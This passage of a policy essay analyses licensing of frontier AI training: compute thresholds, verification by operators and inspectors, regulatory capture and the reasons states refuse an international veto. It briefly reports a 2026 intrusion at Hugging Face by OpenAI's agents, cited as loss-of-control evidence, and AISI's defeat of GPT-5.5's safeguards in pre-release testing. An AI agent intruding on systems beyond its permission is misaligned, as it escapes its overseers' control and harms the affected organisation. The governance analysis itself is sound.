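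The limit is meant to make a large secret run impractically slow. At half their peak speed, 16 H100s perform about 8 × 10¹⁵ useful FLOP/s (16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.5).

| Amount of training | Its status in the MIRI draft | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Approval required above this | Two weeks |
| 10²³ FLOP | Post-training banned above this | Nearly five months |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | All training banned above this | Four years |

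Scher and colleagues give times half as long because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which is about twice as fast. On either assumption, the limit makes it much harder to train a large new model but does little to stop people improving a model they can already download. This gap matters because much of the recent progress has come from post-training.

A lower limit would help, and the draft mentions eight chips as a possibility. But Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find, so even the limit of 16 would depend heavily on sales records and people willing to report violations.

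### When the operator is the developer

Banks that check for money laundering are usually checking their customers, but many AI developers run their own data centres and would be checking themselves. Google, Meta and xAI operate their own largest sites. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their capacity, partly from their own investors. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, though Google also competes with both developers. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced plans to build data centres for their own use, OpenAI with SoftBank and Oracle, and Anthropic with Fluidstack, a smaller operator.

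Ownership of the chips is concentrated too. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, or 78%, to particular companies, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It attributes another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't always reveal where it is, and Epoch's catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15% of the chips.

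The main weakness of relying on operators is that a developer may also be the operator. If Tarn owned its data centre, it would check its own licence and report its own violations. Heim and colleagues admit that a developer and an operator with close financial ties have unusually strong reasons to file false reports together. They propose applying the same duties to a company's internal use and adding outside checks and whistleblower protection. Governments could also license the operators themselves, or restrict the partnerships that create the strongest incentives to misreport.

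Most treaty proposals rely less on operators than on inspections and chip tracking. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only two would require operators to check their customers' identities, while seven include on-site inspectors and seven include a register of chip locations.

#### Inspectors and chip registers

An inspector can check what Tarn says about the size of its data centre against the chip manufacturer's delivery records and the electricity company's figure for the site's power use, about 20 megawatts. The chip register should start at the factory, because some developers, such as Google, design their own chips, and TSMC's dominance leaves few factories to watch. The MIRI draft would also require 14 days' notice and approval before anyone moved AI chips, and would count a broken chip as working until inspectors had certified its destruction.

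It's harder to establish what the chips were used for. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which the operator logs every job and inspectors repeat a sample of them to check the log. The aim is to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run.

Tarn's 20,000 chips provide 175 million chip-hours a year. A secret run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need about 7 million of them, so to rule one out Tarn would have to account for 96% of the total, which seems achievable. But a run of 10²² FLOP would need only 7,000 chip-hours, so Tarn would have to account for 99.996%. A low threshold is therefore hard to enforce even inside a large, fully declared data centre, unless inspectors can monitor the chips directly or limit the connections between them.

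Inspectors can reliably stop a training run at a site they know about by having the electricity cut off. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think hidden sites are a harder problem than declared ones. Cutting the power to a whole site would also stop whatever hospitals, banks and other customers were running there, so a licensing body would want a way to stop one run without affecting the rest.

### Access to chips as a sanction

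Strict rules might drive data centres as well as developers abroad. Heim and colleagues suggest selling advanced chips only to countries that supervise their data centre operators properly. Countries already have a similar reason to follow money-laundering rules, because they want to keep their access to the American banking system.

The threat of cutting off new chips would be strongest against operators that want to stay at the frontier. If frontier runs keep growing fivefold a year, an operator that can host the largest run today but gets no new chips for two years could host only runs one twenty-fifth the size of the largest. The threat would do almost nothing to stop a run already under way, because the operator already has the chips it needs. Heim and colleagues also warn that the policy could damage the American chip industry, and that it would work only while the United States and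 its partners stayed ahead in making chips.

Some proposals would speed up the sanction with chips that stop working unless an authority renews their permission. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop chip controls that could withstand a capable government, and hope to fit them to existing chips within another year or two. But whoever issued the renewals could switch off another country's data centres over an unrelated dispute. Requiring several governments to agree before permission lapsed would reduce that danger, but a government friendly to a violator could then protect it by withholding agreement.

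### One operator under several laws

A cloud company may have its headquarters in one country, its data centre in a second and its customer in a third. In 2018, after Microsoft resisted a warrant for emails it stored in Ireland, the United States passed the CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad. A company can therefore face an American order to hand over records and a European law against doing so. The EU's highest court has twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States.

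Under a licensing treaty, one government could order the company hosting Tarn to report the run while another orders it to keep the run secret. Heim and colleagues suggest that operators report to the customer's own government, which would share some of the information with other governments. That could work between allies, but it would be much less convincing between the United States and China, since each would depend on the other to pass on evidence against its own companies.

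Both governments could also use such records for spying. A 2017 Chinese law requires companies to assist the intelligence services, and in 2022 the American government used its surveillance powers to access at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts. An operator should therefore send the licensing body as little as possible, perhaps only Tarn's licence number, its chip-hours and the dates. An inspector could ask for more if the figures didn't match the licence.

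Privacy is a smaller problem if the rules apply only to very large clusters, because the customers are then companies and laws such as the EU's data protection regulation mainly protect people. The American proposal of 2024 was much broader. It would have required cloud companies to verify every foreign customer, including those not using the cloud for AI. A limit of 16 chips would bring in university departments and small firms, some of which work with medical records. Operators should be able to count these customers' chips and hours without opening their files.

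## Would licensing protect leading firms and leading states?

Critics of AI licensing expect it to lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the companies it supervises at the public's expense. They argue that an application costs about the same for every applicant, which burdens small companies most. They also expect the leading developers to help write the tests, and the regulator to need those developers' expertise to judge the results. As a result, they say, new companies would struggle to enter the market, and developers who want to publish their models' weights might have to stop doing so.

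In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued that keeping AI in a few licensed hands "only benefits incumbents". Their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, adds that AI is harder to restrict than nuclear weapons, which need hard-to-get enriched uranium, because the main techniques for building AI are well known and rivals can match the frontier within months. It argues that a government trying to keep dangerous abilities scarce would have to restrict open weights, then access through companies' servers, and would end up with lasting power over what people may publish. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather build resilience, for example by helping hospitals and power grids find their own software flaws and by screening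 orders for synthetic DNA.

Open-weight developers say that publishing models lets more companies compete. In 2026, Nvidia head Jensen Huang circulated a letter supporting open weights, and BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* reports that Anthropic was the only big AI company that didn't sign. Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models because everyone who runs one needs chips. Free-market critics are more worried about how governments make rules. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* cites its analyst Adam Thierer, who observes that large AI companies often write the regulations themselves because lawmakers don't know enough to do it without them.

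### The cost of applying

Suppose an application takes 20 specialists a year to complete. At $500,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $10 million. The table compares that with the cost of computing at $2 per chip-hour.

| Training run | Cost of computing | $10 million application |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP, the lower threshold in the MIRI draft | $14,000 | About 700 times the cost of the run |
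| Tarn's run, 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $50 million | 20% of the cost |
| A run the size of Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $700 million | 1.4% of the cost |

The first step of the critics' argument is therefore right for low thresholds but much weaker for high ones. A sensible regulator would require less for a $14,000 run, but even a $100,000 application would stop most university projects. Above 10²⁶ FLOP, every applicant can afford to apply. Tarn falls between these groups, as a challenger that is big enough to need a licence but for which the cost would still matter.

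Waiting for approval can cost a firm with a bigger cluster more, because more chips can sit idle. But a company with millions of customers can use its chips to serve them while it waits, which a start-up renting a cluster for a single run can't do.

#### Evidence from medicines and banks

In 1962, Congress began to require proof that new drugs worked. The number of new drugs then fell from about 40 a year to about 16. In a 1973 paper, the economist Sam Peltzman used data from before the law to estimate how many would have appeared without it, and he attributed most of the fall to the law. Other researchers have disputed how much of it the law caused, since introductions of new drugs also fell in Britain. Lacy Glenn Thomas's *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990) found that small companies' research became far less productive under the stricter rules. Large companies' research suffered only moderately,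 and they gained more in sales from having fewer competitors than they lost.

That is the best evidence for the critics, though it didn't keep small companies out for good. Small companies now originate more than half of new American drugs, often selling or licensing them to large companies that handle the late-stage trials. A similar market in AI would let small developers survive as suppliers to Google or OpenAI, which is a limited kind of competition.

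Banking gives less support to the charge that licensing protects leading firms. About 100 new banks a year opened in the United States from 1990 until the financial crisis, but only about three a year opened for some time after 2010. Bankers blamed the rules introduced after the crisis. Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, economists at the Federal Reserve, fitted a model of bank entry to data going back to the 1970s and concluded that low interest rates and a weak economy would have caused at least three-quarters of the decline even without the new rules.

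Neither industry is very similar to frontier AI, where the price of chips already keeps nearly everyone out. A licence can't reduce entry much at 10²⁶ FLOP if only a few companies could pay for a run that size, but it could do a great deal of harm at the level just below.

### Who writes the tests

Gadinis documented how AI companies governed themselves before any law required it, and found that the EU's AI Act copied their system "almost intact". This supports the second step of the argument, although copying a good practice isn't capture. Copying becomes a problem when the details suit one company. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggests that tests should check for digital watermarks in AI-generated images. Google already has a watermarking system, so the requirement would cost it very little.

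The third step, dependence on the industry's expertise, is also partly true. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, whose authors include former AI officials from the NSA and the US standards agency, warns that the people who can test frontier models properly increasingly work for private companies. Testers get access release by release, at the company's discretion and under a confidentiality agreement. Hiring from the companies also creates problems. According to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn 2026), the Trump administration replaced its first choice to lead the Commerce Department's AI testing centre because he had once worked for Anthropic. His replacement left after about three months.

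Government testers can still publish findings that embarrass a developer. Britain's AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release, found a way to defeat all its safeguards, and published the result. AISI needed OpenAI's cooperation, but a licensing body could require the same access.

Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), a study of regulatory capture in American AI policy. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, 13 described direct advocacy, 10 mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned control of information. The interviews give a good picture of how insiders think capture works, but they can't show how often it succeeds.

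Those experts worried mostly about absent or weak regulation, or rules that favoured some policy goals over others. Kapoor and Narayanan, by contrast, predict strict rules that keep rivals out. Leading firms have lobbied both for and against regulation. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, which set safety duties for the largest models. By July 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were calling for outside testing before release. Axios noted that their companies already had the lawyers and security teams to get through such testing, while start-ups and open-source developers would face "a much steeper climb".

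### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 14 July 2026, Hassabis published his plan for an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises stockbrokers, is funded by them, and answers to a federal agency. The AI industry would provide most of the new body's funding, and independent experts and open-source representatives would sit on its board.

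A model would count as frontier if it exceeded certain scores on the body's benchmarks, regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were open. At first, companies would submit such models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them to be sold in the United States. Models below the frontier, including most from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

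Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. Kahn reports that even David Sacks, who has generally opposed anything like licensing, preferred it to direct government regulation. The Treasury secretary helped develop a federal version, but a draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the administration.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then decided to set up a standards authority without federal oversight, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), which relays a report by The Information. They hope to launch it by early 2027. It would reportedly set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, but nobody has said how it would enforce them.

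Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, calls the plan a cartel. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* he compares it to the credit-rating agencies. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) recognised three agencies for use in its rules on brokers' capital, without publishing criteria for others to qualify. After 25 years there were still only three. These agencies then gave top ratings to the mortgage securities that helped cause the 2008 financial crisis. Cohere competes with all three AI companies, so Gomez isn't neutral, but his example is good because the agencies were both protected from competition and too lenient.

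FINRA's record is another reason for caution. In 2021 it gained the power to label high-risk brokers "restricted". SLCG Economic Consulting found that FINRA labelled no firms in the first year, although at least 13 seemed to qualify. A former head of enforcement said some large brokers found it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. SLCG advises law firms that sue brokers, but its count of zero is easy to check.

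Supporters answer that private standards are a reasonable second best. Mueller and Yoo (2026), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, make that argument for standards that companies, users and others agree on through an open process. The planned authority would meet that description only if outsiders had a real say. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…*, accepts a narrow role for such bodies alongside public regulators. Yoshua Bengio sees the practical appeal of starting with a voluntary system but wants independent audits and a clear timetable for making it compulsory.

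As a voluntary club, the authority couldn't keep Cohere or anyone else out of the market. It could if a government later required its certificate, as Hassabis proposed for his original body. Hassabis also wanted that body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. Competition law usually forbids competitors from agreeing to slow down, so it would be much safer for a public authority to make that decision than for a body the competitors control.

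### The parallel with nuclear weapons

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, lets the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 keep their weapons, while all other members promise never to get any. In return, the treaty recognises those members' right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits every member to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to about 12,000, but all five countries still have nuclear weapons. India never joined because it considered the treaty discriminatory.

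An AI licence open to any applicant would not divide countries into legal classes. In practice, the applicants would come from countries with enough chips. Researchers at Oxford University found in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI, and far fewer could host a frontier run. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would not restrict anything most governments can do now. But if they caught up, they would have to ask permission from a body that the leaders had designed.

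The MIRI draft is closer to the NPT, since it lets developers keep their existing large models and, in the newer version, gives American and Chinese inspectors a veto over everyone else's runs. But it is better for latecomers than the NPT in one respect, because its ceiling would also stop the United States and China from training larger models, while the NPT let the five nuclear powers build more warheads.

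The promise of peaceful technology is also harder to keep for AI. A power station uses uranium that isn't enriched enough for a bomb, so a supplier can sell reactor fuel without selling bomb material. But the same model weights can help both a hospital's programmers and someone attacking the hospital. The leading states would therefore probably offer access through their own servers, and they could later cut off that access, as the United States did in June 2026. Graylin and Rosenwasser think that episode did lasting damage to trust abroad, and note that even Palantir, an American defence contractor, has advised customers to use open-weight models so that they control their own fate.

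#### What India, China and others ask for

India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 include the principle of "innovation over restraint" and advise against a separate AI law for now. The declaration from the summit India hosted in February 2026 refers to a voluntary charter on the "democratic diffusion" of AI, meant to widen access to basic AI resources. African governments meeting in Kigali in April 2025 called for a $60 billion fund for AI on the continent. These documents are mostly about getting computing power, data and skills. They contain no position on a training licence, but a treaty that offered only restrictions would give these governments little of what they want.

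China presents itself as an ally of developing countries. Its action plan of July 2025 supports open-source development and help for poorer countries. Kahn reports that in July 2026 President Xi Jinping argued that no single country should dominate AI, and offered developing nations Chinese technology and training. The offer also helps China commercially, since countries that build on Chinese models are less likely to buy American ones. If China accepted a licence that restricted open weights, it would give up one of its best ways of winning users abroad.

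### Concentration without licences

Supporters of licensing reply that an unregulated race concentrates power too, since few companies can match Anthropic's spending on compute. A company that uses its best models internally to speed up research could also turn a small lead into a large one before outsiders know about it.

The evidence on whether licensing would protect the leaders is mixed. Kahn describes Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, as almost equal to the best from OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026, so followers were still catching up. Many observers suspected Moonshot had distilled the American models. A licence that required its holders to guard against distillation would make catching up harder, which would improve safety but reduce competition.

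A better version of the reply is that governments already decide who gets frontier models, but without rules. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, calling the present arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". Reddy points out in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that officials used a supposedly voluntary system, within weeks of its creation, to shape the release of two leading models. Informal control favours companies with friends in government. A small developer would have a better chance with published criteria, even demanding ones, and a right of appeal.

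### Remedies

In *Locked Down*, Leicht accepts that governments will take control of frontier AI for security reasons and asks for measures that also distribute some of the power. The table lists the main candidate measures.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| A high threshold, or rules only for the largest developers | Fixed costs for small companies | Costs for a challenger like Tarn |
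| Fees that rise with the size of the run | Fixed costs, if fees also pay for help with applications | Staff time and delay |
| Public money for writing standards | Companies' influence over the tests | The shortage of experts |
| Guaranteed access and permanent public testers | Dependence on companies' expertise | Competition for staff |
| Shared access to licensed models | Countries and researchers without a model of their own | The supplier can still cut them off |
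| Public computing capacity | Entry by universities, start-ups and poorer states | The cost of staying at the frontier |
| Expiry dates | Rules that outlive their reasons | Lobbying at each renewal |

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers instead of particular models. This would spare nearly everyone else, but a growing company would face all the duties at once when it crossed the threshold. Phasing them in over two or three years would ease that transition. None of this would help open-weight developers at the frontier, because the objection to their releases is that they can't be recalled. A licensing body could at least publish which test results would justify a refusal.

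Licensing fees can make a regulator depend on the industry it oversees. The FDA charged about $4.3 million in 2025 to review a new drug with clinical data, though it can waive the fee for a small company's first application. Such fees fund roughly two-thirds of its work on medicines. The Council on Foreign Relations would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment but not for writing the standards. Accounting offers a precedent for separating standard-setting from industry. Gadinis recounts that the profession set up its own international standards committee in 1973. The SEC, a powerful regulator, refused to recognise the committee's rules until it changed. This pressure led to an independent board in 2001, with full-time members who had given up their ties to firms. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards.

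To give regulators access to expertise, Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) recommends outside audits under government oversight, which let a government check companies' claims without hiring a huge staff. Auditors paid by the companies they examine could repeat the failure of the credit rating agencies, so the licensing body should choose the auditor and charge the developer.

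India's national AI programme has gathered about 38,000 chips and rents them out at a subsidised price of around 65 rupees an hour, less than a dollar. Tarn's run would take more than half of those chips for 52 days, even if every one were as fast as an H100. Public capacity on this scale is very useful for research and smaller models, but much too small to produce several national rivals to OpenAI.

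The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) originally had a 25-year term, which gave countries without nuclear weapons a chance to demand more progress on disarmament before they renewed it. In 1995 they agreed to extend it indefinitely, in exchange for promises that the nuclear powers have largely not kept. An AI treaty could preserve this leverage by lapsing every five years unless a majority of the countries without frontier developers voted to renew it. The leading states would then have to keep providing the access they had promised, though they might refuse to sign a treaty that others could end.

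## Why do states refuse to give an international body a veto?

Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and neither country's government has offered to let an international body veto a model. Both governments had to explain their positions in September 2026, when the UN General Assembly and the Security Council discussed AI in the same week. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the Assembly's general debate, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

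Bengio told the Security Council on 23 September that frontier developers should need a licence. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, quotes his complaint that companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions". Sam Altman and Dario Amodei asked for less at the same meeting. Their proposals, as reported in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), did not include an authority that could refuse a model. Altman wanted common standards for measuring what models can do, and fast reporting of incidents. Amodei wanted common tests, ways for states to verify each other's commitments, and agreements narrow enough for every country to accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

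The United States rejected even this. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, as Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports. Kratsios had already told the Council in September 2025 that the UN would not dictate American AI policy, according to the Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*.

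### The call by 21 countries

On 22 September the Dutch government published a joint call by leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Norway, Finland and Singapore among the signatories. The signatories want mandatory testing before a model's launch, with enough access for outside experts to judge the risks. They also ask UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and bring states together when AI passes agreed capability thresholds.

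Such a body could find that Tarn's model had passed a threshold and call a meeting about it, but only a national government could stop the release.

The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India did not sign. Most of the countries that did sign gave up fairly little, because limits on frontier developers would mainly affect foreign companies. The Netherlands does have some influence through ASML's chipmaking machines.

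Some of the absent governments also want international rules. France convened the Council meeting, and its foreign minister said that countries must now regulate AI as they had regulated the atom. But President Macron told the General Assembly that a race to develop frontier models was under way and that France intended to take part.

### What China has offered

Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, told the Council that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI and that developing countries should have a bigger say. Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) reports that he called for a widely accepted global framework to be set up soon. He also invited more countries to join the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. He said it had now been set up in Shanghai as the first intergovernmental organisation for AI. But he insisted that every country has the right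 to choose its own AI technology, products and services.

China had taken the same position before. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supports discussing an international AI institution within the UN and favours testing systems according to their risk, while stressing national sovereignty. Its action plan of July 2025 also gives the UN a central role. China doesn't offer in any of these documents to let an outside body refuse a Chinese model, and it doesn't appear to have made that offer publicly elsewhere.

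China does not object to prior approval itself, because its own internet regulator already decides which chatbots may launch. China and the United States disagree sharply about whether the world needs common AI rules, but both want to keep the final decision about their own models.

### Fear that a rival will cheat

A government that accepts a veto may give up training runs while its rival continues in secret. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme after joining it.

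Inspectors don't need to catch every violation, however. Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, argued in the 1980s that verification was good enough if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. Larger forbidden runs are easier to detect in time because they take longer on the same hardware. A cluster of about 10,000 H100s, just too small for satellites to find reliably, would need about 290 days for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which would give inspectors and informants months to discover it. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take only 29 days.

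A state that has kept its promise still has its chips, so if it discovers another state's secret run, it can start its own. The cheating state's lead may then last only months, but this will do little to reassure a government that expects AI to speed up AI research so much that a few months could be decisive. Verification can address the fear of cheating fairly well for the very largest runs, but better training methods will keep making smaller runs more dangerous.

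### Inspections that expose secrets

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, 2020) argues that the need for inspections can stop rivals from agreeing to build fewer weapons, even though building them is expensive and often leaves neither side safer. Inspections thorough enough to prove compliance may also show an enemy what to attack. If every level of inspection is either too weak to reassure one side or too revealing for the other, no agreement is possible.

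Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this problem in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, the arms competition between the world wars, and the Cold War. These contests account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq had some reason to worry. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the UN inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi security services.

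In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that agreements are hardest to reach when a technology is widespread in both the economy and the armed forces and inspectors can't easily tell its military uses from its civilian ones. Frontier AI fits that description, since the same data centre can serve a bank and an air force.

The Chemical Weapons Convention limits what inspectors learn. When they arrive at short notice to investigate a suspected violation, the host state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict inspectors to a random selection of rooms. No member is known to have requested such an inspection, so these protections are largely untested.

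Similar rules could let inspectors enforce a ceiling on compute by counting Tarn's chips and chip-hours, without seeing its methods. A body that judges each run on its merits also needs the training plan, the security arrangements and the safety case. Case-by-case licensing therefore exposes more secrets than a flat ban, so a government that cares mainly about secrecy could find the ban easier to accept, even though it forbids more.

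### Expected gains

American officials often defend their refusal by pointing to economic growth. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said in June that governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" instead of restriction, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). Better models could also bring military advantages, such as faster cyberattacks and better intelligence gathering, and neither the United States nor China wants the other to get them first.

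A veto over a few of the largest runs would leave much of the economic gain untouched, because companies could keep selling the models they already have. AI also causes harms that governments can already see. British prime minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according to a transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, called AI-driven cyber risk the most immediate threat to financial stability, as Stan (2026) notes in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*.

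Military advantages are harder to give up, though states have done it. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to build nationwide defences against each other's missiles. Each expected the other to respond to a new defence by building more missiles, so any advantage would have been expensive and short-lived. Martin and Kelly make a similar argument for restraint at the AI frontier, but it is less persuasive to a government that expects to stay ahead. The United States left the missile treaty in 2002, when Russia was much weaker than the Soviet Union had been.

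### Distrust of whoever holds the votes

If the licensing body had a council of 15 governments that decided by majority, eight countries without a frontier developer could stop an American or Chinese company's most important training run. Smaller countries have the opposite worry, that the leading powers would control the body for their own benefit. Developing countries already fear exclusion, and in June the Dutch lost access to Anthropic's models because of an American decision, as Aerdts confirmed.

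In 1946 the Soviet Union opposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international authority control of atomic energy. Under the plan, no country could have vetoed punishments for violations, and the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working.

Powerful states usually prefer bodies whose decisions they can block. Each of the five permanent members can block a Security Council resolution. The United States holds about 16% of the votes in the International Monetary Fund, enough to block the most important decisions, which need 85%. The same arrangement would work badly for AI licences. If runs could go ahead unless the body refused them, the United States and China would each block any refusal of their own companies' runs, and the body could restrain only other countries' companies. If runs needed approval from both, as in the newer MIRI draft, each could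 stop the other's companies but couldn't guarantee approval for its own.

Limiting refusals to listed grounds and allowing appeals would reduce the danger of abuse. The United States and China would also have a reason not to abuse the veto, since an official who blocked a rival's training run out of spite could expect retaliation against the next application from their own country. But retaliation could lead both sides to refuse every application, which would satisfy MIRI but clearly not the American and Chinese governments.

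### Constitutional limits

An American president can't ratify a treaty without the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 vote. In 1996 Bill Clinton signed a treaty banning nuclear tests, and the Senate rejected it three years later by 51 votes to 48. New START, a 2010 agreement with Russia on nuclear weapons, passed by 71 votes to 26, only six more than it needed.

Congress can also approve an international agreement by passing an ordinary law, which needs a majority in each house. The United States joined the North American Free Trade Agreement this way in 1993, with 61 votes in the Senate, too few for a treaty. American law also lets Congress approve agreements that limit arms this way.

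A second obstacle would remain after ratification, because US courts might not enforce the international body's decisions. In a 2006 case about the Montreal Protocol, an environmental group argued that the US government had allowed more use of methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer, than the treaty's members had agreed to. A federal appeals court ruled that American courts couldn't enforce decisions the members made after ratification unless Congress had turned them into law. It warned that enforcing them without Congress could unconstitutionally give an international body the power to make American law.

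Congress could try to avoid this by having an American regulator issue the licences and requiring it to refuse one whenever the international body objected. A court might treat that as the same transfer of power in another form. Letting the regulator overrule an objection, as long as the regulator gave reasons, would be safer, but then the international body would have no veto.

Other countries have fewer such obstacles. Germany's constitution lets parliament transfer sovereign powers to international organisations by law. In China, a committee of the legislature ratifies important treaties, and the Communist Party controls the legislature. Yet China hasn't offered an international body a veto either, so constitutional limits can't be the main reason for refusal. They would matter most if an American president decided to support a veto and then needed the votes to approve it.

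### Disagreement about the danger

Governments don't agree on what a veto would prevent. Trump has acknowledged some risks from AI but called warnings of an existential threat a "HOAX", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. Bengio told the Council the dangers were "real and imminent". Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, was the victim of the July intrusion, yet he warned the Council against letting fear drive decisions. He thought the biggest risk was that only a few companies and countries would have powerful AI.

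The incidents of 2026 narrowed this dispute but did not end it. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents over five days, so governments can no longer dismiss loss of control as purely theoretical. But an intrusion that people eventually stopped is consistent with either a small or a large chance of catastrophe. Britain's AISI wrote to Burnham on 29 November that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", but in the same sentence it called itself "highly uncertain".

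Governments have sometimes agreed on controls before the science was settled. They signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, six months before a panel led by NASA reported strong evidence that man-made chemicals were mainly responsible for the Antarctic ozone hole. The first limits were modest, and members tightened them in 1990. Chemical companies could develop substitutes for the banned products, but a company that can't train its next frontier model has no obvious substitute. The protocol is therefore a better precedent for common tests or incident reports, which governments could strengthen later, than for an immediate veto.

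### When is accepting a veto rational?

A simple game with two states, A and B, shows how these reasons affect one another. Each state either accepts the veto or refuses it. Safe AI is worth 10 points to each. If only one state refuses, it gains a lead worth 6 points and the other loses 6. A catastrophe would cost each state 100 points, whoever caused it.

Suppose first that A thinks the danger is low, with a 1% chance of catastrophe if one state refuses and 2% if both do. Then suppose A thinks it is high, with chances of 10% and 15%. For simplicity, assume the chance is zero in either case if both states accept. If A thinks the danger is high and A alone refuses, for example, it gets 10 + 6 − (10% × 100) = 6 points.

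| A's choice | B's choice | A's result, low danger | A's result, high danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Accept | 10 | 10 |
| Refuse | Accept | 15 | 6 |
| Accept | Refuse | 3 | −6 |
| Refuse | Refuse | 8 | −5 |

If A thinks the danger is low, it does better by refusing, whatever B does. B reasons in the same way, so both refuse and get 8 points, although both would prefer the 10 they would get if both accepted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Good inspections could help if each state promised to accept only as long as the other did, because A would then have to choose between 10 points and 8. But a veto also has drawbacks, such as exposed secrets and harmless runs that the body wrongly blocks. If those drawbacks took away more than 2 points, A would still be right to refuse.

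If A thinks the danger is high, its best choice depends on B. Accepting is better if B accepts (10 against 6), and refusing is slightly better if B refuses (−5 against −6). Let t be the probability that B accepts and keeps its word. A should accept when

10t − 6(1 − t) > 6t − 5(1 − t),

which is true when t is above 20%. If the veto itself costs A 2 points, t has to be above 60%. At a cost of 4 points or more, A shouldn't accept on these terms even if it is certain of B.

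States' beliefs about the danger therefore have to change first. Trust matters too, but when the danger is low, even complete trust secures only a small gain, which the drawbacks of the veto can easily outweigh. In this game, a state no longer gains by breaking ranks once a single racing state creates more than a 6% chance of catastrophe. A government that values its lead at 30 points would have to believe the chance was 30% before it stopped racing, which helps explain why the leading country may be the last to agree.

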